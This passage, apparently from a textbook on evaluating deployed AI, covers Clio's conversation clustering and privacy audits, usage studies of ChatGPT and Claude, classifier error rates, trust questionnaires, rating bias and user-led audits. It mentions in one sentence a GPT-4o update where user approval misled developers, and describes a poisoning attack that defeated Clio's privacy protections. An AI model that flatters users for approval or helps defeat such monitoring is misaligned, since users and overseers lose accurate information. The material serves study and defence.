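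Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its software displays a warning when the risk passes 80%. One night the model estimates a patient's risk at 86%, the nurse does not respond, and four hours later the patient is in intensive care. The log contains the patient's readings, the estimate, the model version, the lack of a response and the outcome, but not what was on the nurse's screen. The nurse may have seen the warning and taken it for another false alarm, in which case the hospital needs fewer false alarms or better training. Or the software may have hidden the warning because it had shown a similar one an hour earlier, in which case the developers need to change that rule. The log fits both explanations, and a check of the model's accuracy would find no fault because its estimate was right.

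### How Clio summarises conversations

Nobody can read millions of chatbot conversations one by one, and reading them would expose things that people wrote in confidence. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described a way round both problems. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, built Clio to find patterns in conversations without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

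1. **Extract facets.** A small language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Ordinary code records simpler facts, such as the number of messages.
2. **Cluster.** Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings into groups.
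3. **Remove small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A larger model takes a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model grades each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio deletes any group whose description contains private information.

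The sorting algorithm, k-means, starts with k centres placed among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two moves until the groups settle. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres:

total = Σ ‖eᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and cᵢ is the centre of its group. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can run to thousands, and Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings. For instance, it placed a request for a caption for a small business's video in a group about social media captions, which it put under social media content, within digital marketing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

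To test Clio's groupings, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set of conversations, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics. The test was easier than real use because the researchers supplied the correct headings and Clio only had to match its groups to them. Claude models were also sorting conversations that Claude had written. A manual check of real conversations is therefore more persuasive. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there. Most of the faulty summaries came from long conversations on several topics.

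An automated auditor graded 5,000 real conversations for privacy at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the final group descriptions.

Clio has also helped Anthropic find faults in its other safeguards. The company uses classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, to flag conversations that may break its rules. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (correlation 0.71), so the team examined the groups where they differed. The classifiers were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain so many personal details, and discussions among Dungeons & Dragons players about their characters' fighting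 strength. They were also missing translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic forbids. The developers could not have identified any of these groups from an overall error rate.

### What people do with ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, studied ChatGPT, a much larger product. By July 2025, it had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. The team sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details from the messages. A language model then assigned each message to categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers saw only the categories.

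The share of ChatGPT messages that concerned paid work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, to 716 million a day, but other uses grew even faster. By then, tests made up mainly of office tasks would have covered about a quarter of what people used ChatGPT for. Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing made up about 77% of conversations. Among active users whose first names suggested a gender, the share with typically masculine names fell from about 80% in the months after the launch to 48% by June 2025.

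These categories are only as good as the classifier, so the team compared its choices with those of human reviewers on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. The comparison used Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the model judged whether a message concerned work, its kappa with the reviewers' most common answer was 0.83, higher than the reviewers' average agreement with one another (0.66). The model was far less reliable at judging whether users were satisfied, which it did by looking for signs of pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message. Its kappa was only 0.14, and the reviewers hardly agreed with one another either (0.20).

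The satisfaction scores are the study's only direct evidence of where people struggle. Good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in personal and playful conversations, by 2.7 to one in technical help, and by 1.7 to one in requests involving images and other media. These differences may arise because people have more trouble with images and code, or because they express more warmth in a friendly chat. A kappa of 0.14 is too low to show which explanation is right.

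The ratio of good to bad interactions rose from about three to one in late 2024 to more than four to one by mid-2025. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons offer a rough way to correct this figure. In a sample of about 60,000 rated answers, interactions with a thumbs-down were classified as "good" about as often as "bad", while those with a thumbs-up were classified as "good" 9.5 times as often as "bad". With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula converts a rise in the raw share of good interactions from 75% to 80% into a rise in satisfied users from about 62% to 74%. If the correction is right, a larger share of users were unhappy than the raw scores suggest, but that share was falling faster. The calculation leaves out the many messages with no clear reaction, and people who press rating buttons may differ from those who don't.

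Usage figures also vary between products, so findings about one chatbot's users are a poor guide to another's. Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in a 2025 study by Handa and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from comparing all ChatGPT messages with only work-related Claude conversations. But technical help, including programming, made up only about 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025, so most of the gap remains.

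### Counting rare signs of distress

Developers can use the same kind of classification to look for people in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) included estimates of how often users showed signs of serious distress.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
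| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about a million people. OpenAI calls these figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods improve. The announcement does not give the number of conversations behind them or the classifier's error rates, and error rates matter a great deal when measuring something this rare.

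If 500 of a million messages (0.05%) contain signs of suicidal thinking, a classifier that catches 90% of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages, it adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only 31% of the flagged messages are real cases, and the raw count gives a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate. The false alarms also make progress hard to see, because halving the number of real cases would reduce the number of flagged messages by only about 16%.

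Counting users instead of messages makes the problem worse, because each message is another chance for a false alarm. ChatGPT's users sent about 26 messages a week on average. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only one message in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 0.26% of users every week:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^26 ≈ 0.0026

That is more than OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning, so that estimate depends on a lower error rate than this, a second check of the flagged cases, or repeated errors about the same few people.

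People can check the flagged messages and remove the false alarms, but missed cases are much harder to count. In the example, the 50 missed cases are scattered among almost a million unflagged messages, so reviewers who read 10,000 of those at random would find about half a case on average. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. As well as analysing real traffic, it tests its models on difficult conversations chosen because they are likely to draw out bad responses. Those tests can show whether a model handles a crisis better than its predecessor, but not how many users are in crisis.

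### Letting outsiders ask the questions

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the questions in these studies of their own products. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside teams wrote the questions. Anthropic ran the analysis using Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations for each team from April and May 2026. Only the combined results left its servers. The contracts let Anthropic review the work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but did not let it block a finding because it was embarrassing.

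A group at Stanford studied how people share work with Claude. In over half of the conversations, people handed over a consequential task, meaning one that affects other people or is hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations the person still set the direction, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. The researchers also found that friction was common but often productive, because a failed first attempt pushed people to clarify what they wanted. A design team that counted every repeated request as a failure would therefore misinterpret its logs.

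METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is using conversations with Claude's coding tool to study how much time the tool saves. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares that with the time the task actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study and found that the two correlated. But as with Flu Trends, estimates can correlate with the true values and still be too high overall, which would exaggerate the time saved.

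A third team, at Oxford, found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. The data cannot show whether warmth lifted people's mood or cheerful people drew warmer replies. The measurements of mood are also uncertain. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Clio's published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, and that the original study did not validate Clio's judgements of users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

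The wording of a question can create a finding. If researchers ask for the problem in each conversation and offer no "nothing notable" option, Claude will name a problem in every one, however small. The group descriptions can then exaggerate it, so that ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading groups. The teams had tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked on WildChat failed on Claude's data.

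Anthropic advises against using these open-ended groups of conversations to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and each conversation can belong to only one group, although about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends counting with classifiers that have fixed categories, and using the groups only to understand what each category contains.

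### Who holds which part of the record

In the sepsis example, three organisations could each hold part of the audit trail. The company that runs the model has the patient's readings and the model's estimate. The firm that built the hospital's software knows which warnings the software displayed. The hospital knows what happened to the patient. None of them could work out the cause of a failure alone, and the model's developer might never learn that it had happened.

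Large studies of usage, including Tamkin and colleagues' published results on Claude and the ChatGPT study, leave out business customers, as did the 2026 pilot. They also leave out products that other firms build on the same models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. These are often the settings where a mistake affects a patient, a client or an employee.

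A developer can misread a trend when use moves from one channel to another. The share of ChatGPT messages asking for technical help fell from 12% to about 5% in a year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding tools that reach OpenAI's models through the API. But total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of technical requests in ChatGPT roughly doubled. Someone who saw only the percentages might have concluded that people were giving up on AI for programming.

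Rao and colleagues list both problems among the obstacles to monitoring. They write that organisations share too little information about data, model components and incidents, and that logging is difficult when a system runs across many computers and companies. The firms could partly address these problems by agreeing before release on a common reference number for each case, advance notice of model changes, and who may request which records after a failure. The hospital could then match its outcome to the right estimate and screen without giving the other two firms its full patient records.

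### Privacy against detail

An investigator needs a complete record of an event, but systems like Clio protect people by removing the details that make an event recognisable. Anthropic therefore runs Clio in two ways. For research, staff see only combined results. For safety investigations, Clio skips the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the company could not otherwise act against people who break its rules. In these investigations, users' privacy depends on who has access and what the company allows them to do, rather than on the method of analysis.

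Minimum group sizes also hide rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, however serious. Other privacy rules can bias a sample. The ChatGPT study left out deleted conversations, people who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and users who gave their age as under 18. Each exclusion is reasonable, but people may be especially likely to delete a conversation about an illness or a crisis, and teenagers may run into different problems from adults.

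The protections can fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with real conversations from WildChat. They assumed an attacker who could add conversations to the data and who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker could work out the target's illness from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and was almost always correct when confident. The automated privacy audit missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when the pool of conversations was larger.

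Anthropic commissioned its own test from a group at Imperial College London, which tried for two weeks to identify people from the pilot's results and could not. The group did link one set of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The Imperial group worked only from published material and did not plant conversations, so its result does not contradict the attack. Anthropic considers planting impractical, partly because it announces a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the plans in advance.

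Random sampling lends some support to Anthropic's side of the argument. If a study samples one conversation in every 1,000, any particular conversation has a 0.1% chance of being included. An attacker trying to expose one specific person would usually fail, but one who would accept any of thousands of targets would have better odds.

A formal guarantee would not depend on guesses about attackers. The best-known one is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. For any possible result R, and any two sets of data that differ by one conversation,

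P(R with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(R without it)

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including someone's conversation can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. A simple way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise, which at this setting changes the count by about 10 on average. That hardly matters for a group of 10,000 conversations, but it can hide a group of 20. Annamalai and colleagues name one conversation-analysis system, URANIA, that offers formal guarantees. Tamkin and colleagues considered them too difficult to apply to Clio's detailed written descriptions.

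### What the records leave out

Even with a complete log, an analyst cannot be sure what a person meant. A nurse, a novelist and a person in crisis may ask about a dangerous dose of a medicine in identical words. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and staff concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service only after investigating them. The same difficulty arises with ordinary requests. Chatterji and colleagues describe their categories of intent as the best guesses a human reader would make, since nobody observed the intention itself.

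Logs also usually end when the person closes the window, and they rarely show whether the person followed the advice, whether it helped, or what they would have done without it. How often people accept or override an output indicates how much they rely on it, but not whether they were right to. A team has to ask people for their reasons. Anthropic now tells people who take part in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude, so that its researchers can relate their views to their use of the product.

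## Trust, satisfaction and reliance: asking and observing users

A team can learn why people rely on or ignore a system by asking them or watching them work. The team also has to compare what people say with what they do, because people can be pleased with a system that misleads them.

### Trust that matches the system

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and applies it to machines. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Usage figures are a poor measure of trust, since a pilot may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, and an employee may distrust a system but be required to use it.

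Too much or too little trust in a system can cause harm. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, where people rely on a system in situations it cannot handle, while distrust tends to lead to disuse, where they reject help they should accept.

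A user's trust can match a system's average accuracy but still be wrong in particular cases. Suppose a model reads 95% of adults' scans correctly and 70% of children's, and 80% of the scans come from adults. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A radiologist who expects 90% accuracy for every patient trusts it slightly too little with adults and far too much with children. Lee and See say that such trust lacks functional specificity, because it does not distinguish between the system's different tasks. Trust lacks temporal specificity when it does not follow changes in the system's capability over time.

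Clinicians' trust in AI seems to depend on the situation. In a survey of 57 clinicians, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that 75% trusted AI somewhat or strongly for stable patients on a ward, but 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care. Strong distrust rose from 2% to 12%. A single average would have hidden this difference. The answers do not show whether the clinicians' trust was well calibrated, since that depends on how accurate the AI is for each kind of patient. Greater caution may be sensible where a mistake could kill someone, even if the AI is equally accurate for both groups.

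### The standard questionnaire and its faults

Researchers most often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system, such as "The system is dependable", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Many researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12 into a single score.

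According to the HRI Scale Database's expert review, *Trust in Automation* (2025), the questionnaire's developers tested single words and then turned them into statements without reporting how. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues reported in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* that the questionnaire is skewed towards positive ratings, so a score above the midpoint does not prove that users trust the product.

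The single score is also doubtful. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 American adults two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. Each person saw one system work properly and the other fail. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Questionnaire scores differed clearly between working and failing systems. The working chatbot scored 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the failing one scored 2.00 and 4.81.

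The team then used factor analysis, which tests how many underlying attitudes best explain the pattern of answers. A model with one attitude failed all three of the team's main measures of fit. A model with separate attitudes of trust and distrust passed two and came closer on the third. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95, which is close to perfect opposites.

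Two users with different attitudes can therefore get similar scores. Suppose one user trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, and rates every statement 5. Another has hardly used it and rates every statement 3. Their combined scores are

(7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12 = 4.17  and  (7 × 3 + 5 × 5) / 12 = 3.83

The first user has learned where the chatbot fails, and the second has not yet formed a view. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting separate averages for the seven trust statements and the five distrust statements.

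Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that their result may instead reflect people answering negative statements differently from positive ones. Their participants also watched videos instead of using a system themselves. Even so, reporting two averages takes little extra work. The team should also keep the wording the same from one survey to the next. Over half of publications change it, according to one estimate they cite, and few check whether the altered version still measures the same thing.

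### Counting good and bad reliance

More trusting people are not always more careless. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. A team has to compare users' decisions with ground truth to find out whether they rely on a system appropriately, accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

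Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right:

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| User rejects | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is 93.5%, which looks like a success. But if rejecting a right recommendation always causes an error, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to a correct result, the user and system together are right in

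(855 + 20) / 1,000 = 87.5%

of cases. The system alone would be right in 90%. The users corrected 20 of its errors and added 45 of their own.

An evaluator can learn very little about this result from the acceptance rate. If users had accepted all 900 right recommendations and 35 wrong ones, the rate would still be 93.5%, but the pair would be right 96.5% of the time. At the same acceptance rate, the pair would be right only 83.5% of the time if users had accepted all 100 wrong recommendations and 835 right ones.

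More trust would help these users a little, since accepting every recommendation would raise their accuracy to 90%. To do better than the system alone, they have to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. They could do this by catching at least 46 of the 100 errors or by cutting their mistaken rejections from 45 to below 20. A design that raised trust without helping them spot errors could not achieve either.

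These sums count all errors as equally serious. If each of the 20 errors the users caught would have done more than 2.25 times as much harm as each of the 45 they added, the users made the system safer but less accurate. The sums also assume that people who reject a wrong recommendation know the right answer. If they find it only half the time, the pair's accuracy falls to 86.5%.

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing labels by inventing the cases. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), clinicians, mostly nurses, read 21 fictional cases in a row. For each one, they accepted or rejected a recommendation that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, and rated their trust in it. Deliberately giving wrong recommendations in real care would be unsafe, so a team with a deployed system has to label a random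 sample of real decisions instead.

Even when the system's decisions are labelled correct or incorrect, users may have a good reason for a rejection that looks mistaken. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system, some of them since its introduction several years earlier. They sometimes overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. These overrides would count as user errors in the table above, although the experts were pursuing a goal that the system's definition of "correct" left out.

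Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations of medical AI based on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to show when the AI is useful to clinicians. Their position paper does not test better measures, and a team that doesn't count how often users accept the AI's errors could easily overlook a dangerous habit. But they are right that such counts need interpreting. Before a team redesigns a product to stop users rejecting correct recommendations, it should ask them why they rejected a sample of those recommendations.

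### How trust changes with experience

Most experiments on reliance last a single session, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out, so they cannot show whether an effect persists. Some controlled trials follow people for longer, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that these typically run for only weeks.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students filled in a trust questionnaire at the start and end of an 80-minute class and again after a ten-day project. In the project they used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

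Average trust rose over the study. Students said they trusted Copilot more after seeing it produce correct code and learning how it draws on the rest of a program, while its wrong suggestions were one of their main reasons for trusting it less. After the project, many stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check or correct its work. Their trust seems to have become more specific as well as higher, which is what good calibration requires. But the study had no comparison group, and the instructor gave demonstrations in class, so teaching may have raised trust as much as experience did. The questionnaire also could not show whether students had become better at rejecting bad code.

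Different kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that they came to see AI as more reliable but grew more sceptical about the safety of their data. The average rating for data safety fell from 5.5 in the second survey to 4.9 in the third. A general question such as "Do you trust this product?" would mix the two opinions.

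Over several years, the logistics experts came to trust their planning system, although they could clearly describe its faults. Frequent efforts to improve it disrupted that trust and made the system harder to understand and control. An update can remove a fault that users had learned to work around and introduce others that they do not yet expect, so for a time they may judge less well when to rely on the system, even if its accuracy score has risen.

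Long studies can also make trust appear to grow when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 people start with an average trust of 4, and the 30 most sceptical, whose average is 2, stop using the product. The average among the remaining 70 is

(100 × 4 − 30 × 2) / 70 = 4.86

Comparing the same people at each stage, as Shah and colleagues did, prevents this mistake. The team still has to find the people who left and ask them why, since they may know most about what is wrong.

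Experience does not guarantee that people learn. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use feedback from an AI. Studies of trust over time rarely check whether people keep the skill to do the work unaided.

### Why ratings mislead

People who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button are rarely typical of all users. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

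If b is the share of sessions that are bad, and users rate a share r₁ of bad sessions and r₂ of good ones, then the share of ratings that are negative is

b × r₁ / (b × r₁ + (1 − b) × r₂)

Suppose that 10% of sessions are bad, and users rate 5% of those and 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 sessions, the team receives 50 negative ratings and 90 positive ones, so 36% of ratings are negative. The team then improves the product and bad sessions fall to 8%, but unhappy users have become more willing to complain and now rate 7% of bad sessions. Out of another 10,000 sessions, the team receives 56 negative ratings and 92 positive ones, so the negative share rises to 38% even though bad sessions fell by a fifth.

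Ratings can also be too favourable. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinicians pressed a button to send a de-identified patient record to a language model, which commented on the diagnosis or treatment. Over eight months, they rated 31% of its 75,519 responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, leaving about 120 thumbs-down.

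If clinicians were ten times less likely to rate a bad response than a good one, about 5% of the responses would have been bad instead of 0.5%. Nobody knows the real ratio. Even if every clinician had rated every response, a thumbs-up would show only that the clinician liked the advice, not that it was correct. User approval misled OpenAI's developers in this way when they released an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

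### Reaching people who do not volunteer

The simplest remedy is to choose sessions at random and ask those users for a rating. Suppose a team asks 1,000 people, 600 reply, and 60 of them are unhappy. The team would estimate that 10% of users are unhappy, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. But that margin doesn't account for the 400 who did not reply. The unhappy share of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if those 400 were all happy, to 46%, if they were all unhappy. Getting more of the chosen people to answer is therefore more useful than sending the question to thousands of others.

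Short surveys can help measure trust. *Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a trial in which gig drivers used a scheduling tool on seven days within two weeks. The trial measured their initial trust with five questions, one for each aspect of trust in a longer questionnaire.

Weighting can correct for some groups of users answering less often than others. Suppose half of the users are frequent and half occasional, and the team surveys 1,000 of each. Of the 400 frequent users who reply, 20 are unhappy, as are 20 of the 100 occasional users who reply. Without weighting, 40 out of 500 are unhappy, or 8%. If the team counts each frequent user's reply 2.5 times and each occasional user's ten times, so that each group represents the 1,000 people asked, the figure becomes 12.5%. But weighting cannot correct for unhappy users answering more often than happy ones within a group, because the team does not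 know how the users who did not reply felt.

In a diary study, people write a few lines each time they use a system, or at the end of the day, for a week or more. Diaries can record, while the memory is fresh, what happened after the user closed the window, such as whether the advice worked. They are tiring to keep, so busy people drop out. Writing about a tool may also make people use it more thoughtfully than usual.

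Observation can reveal what people forget or choose not to mention. At Penda, researchers used seven journey-mapping sessions to study the consultation from login to follow-up. They identified up to five points at which a clinician decided whether to use the assistant or follow its advice. A log of button presses would have shown only some of these decisions. However, people may behave more carefully when watched, and few teams have the resources to observe more than a handful of them.

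### What interviews add

Obong'o and colleagues also held interviews and group discussions with staff, 42 of whom took part in the study. Staff described faults that the nearly perfect ratings had not shown. Four people said the assistant misidentified medicines, for instance by mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Others said it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya, or treatment for dehydration and diabetes that differed from national guidelines.

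The interviews also explained why clinicians did not always use the assistant. Use had grown from 4% of visits to 47%, but the logs could not show how the other visits differed. Clinicians said they often skipped the assistant when a case seemed familiar. Obong’o and colleagues see a danger in this, because overconfident clinicians will not ask for help with a case they wrongly believe to be simple. A team with only the logs might have blamed the low use on poor internet connections, which clinicians also complained about, and tried to fix those instead.

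Interviews can show how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, clinicians at an online clinic in Denmark described first making sense of the model, then weighing the risks, and finally relying on it under certain conditions. Charts of the model's uncertainty helped them because they expected such decisions to be ambiguous. This suggests that hiding uncertainty to make a system's output look more certain could reduce experts' trust in it.

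Interviews are much weaker at showing how common a problem is. There were four reports of misidentified medicines among 42 staff, but more staff may have encountered the fault and forgotten it or never noticed it. People may also be reluctant to criticise a tool that their employer built. At Penda, the non-profit organisation PATH chose which staff to interview, which stopped enthusiasts from volunteering but could not remove any reluctance to criticise the tool.

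People can also be wrong about a system's effects. One clinician said a system had significantly improved patients' outcomes, citing a score based on patients' feedback. The score's three-month average had risen from about 74% to 77%, but it measured satisfaction, and the study did not measure patients' health.

### Audits led by users

Users sometimes investigate a system without being asked. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how people detect and examine harmful behaviour in the systems they use every day. Typically someone notices a problem and tells others, the group tests ideas about the cause, and in the best cases the company makes a change.

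In one of the best-known examples, Twitter users suspected in 2020 that the algorithm used to crop large pictures for previews favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted long images with one of each to see which face the preview would keep. Twitter's researchers later compared many pairs of faces and found a difference of four percentage points from equal treatment, in favour of white people. The company then moved away from automatic cropping. The users had found a real problem that the developers had missed, but their most widely shared examples could not show how large it was.

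Later work has tried to make such audits more systematic. In *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a tool for examining software that detects abusive comments. A user rates a small number of comments, a model predicts how they would rate the rest, and the tool shows where these predictions differ most from the software's decisions. Seventeen people without technical training used it to find problems that expert audits had already identified, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, the software missed veiled forms of hate and wrongly flagged slurs that minority groups had reclaimed. The predictions can be wrong, so users have to check the examples before they report a fault.

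### Detecting harm to a group from individual reports

A person whom an algorithm refuses a loan cannot tell whether the refusal was a single mistake or part of a pattern. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a database where people report bad experiences with a particular system, and a statistical test that finds groups who appear in the reports too often. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the system:

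share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting is the number of reports it makes per case of harm, divided by the average number. Suppose a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but submits 17.5% of reports, a ratio of 1.75. If its members make at most 25% more reports per case of harm than average, their risk of harm is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

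Reports arrive one at a time, and checking them repeatedly with an ordinary test would produce too many false alarms. One of the methods that Dai and colleagues use avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 for each group and chooses β, the degree of over-representation that it wants to detect. After each report, it multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (1 − βm) if the person belongs to the group, or 1 − λ × βm if not

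Here m is the group's share of users and λ is the size of the bet, which the method adjusts as it goes. With m = 10%, β = 2 and λ fixed at 1 for simplicity, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group makes up 20% of reports, which is the limit, the stake does not grow on average (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1). If it makes up 40%, the stake tends to grow by about 10% per report.

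The team accepts a 10% risk of at least one false alarm across the 29 groups, so it flags a group when that group's stake reaches 29 / 0.1 = 290. In this example, that takes about 56 reports. The risk stays below 10% however often the team checks the results.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, replaying the reports in the order they arrived. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Two other versions of the test did so after 34 and 69 reports. Published studies confirmed only later that young men were the most affected group. The team also applied the method to mortgage decisions, where it identified known cases of discrimination under several assumptions about who would report.

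The vaccine result is impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also had to estimate how many young men had received the vaccine by multiplying the separate shares for age and sex. A company with an AI product may know even less about its users. For example, in its study of ChatGPT, OpenAI had to guess users' gender from their first names.

The greatest uncertainty is how readily each group reports harm. If news coverage makes young men more likely to report a side effect, their share of reports rises even if their risk does not. If a group reports only half as readily as average, its risk must be 3.5 times the average before its ratio reaches 1.75. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from Dai's team that people may not report at all if the process is too burdensome or they do not know it exists. The test could then miss some of the people who most need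 it.

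## Experiments on live systems

Logs, ratings and reports can show that people do better after a change to a system, but the change may not be the reason. Errors at a clinic might fall after an update because the flu season ended in the same week. To find out whether the update helped, a team has to estimate what would have happened without it. The most reliable way is to choose at random who gets the new version. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and the team can calculate how large such differences are likely to be.

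A team also has to decide how many people to expose to a version that might harm them. The designs below are ordered from least exposure to most.

| Design | Who gets the new version | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody | Accuracy and speed on live data |
| Staged release | A growing share of users | Whether it has frequent or obvious faults |
| A/B test | A random share of users, often briefly | Its average effect on whatever the team measures |
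| Stepped introduction | Every site, starting in random order | Its effect at working sites, after allowing for changes over time |
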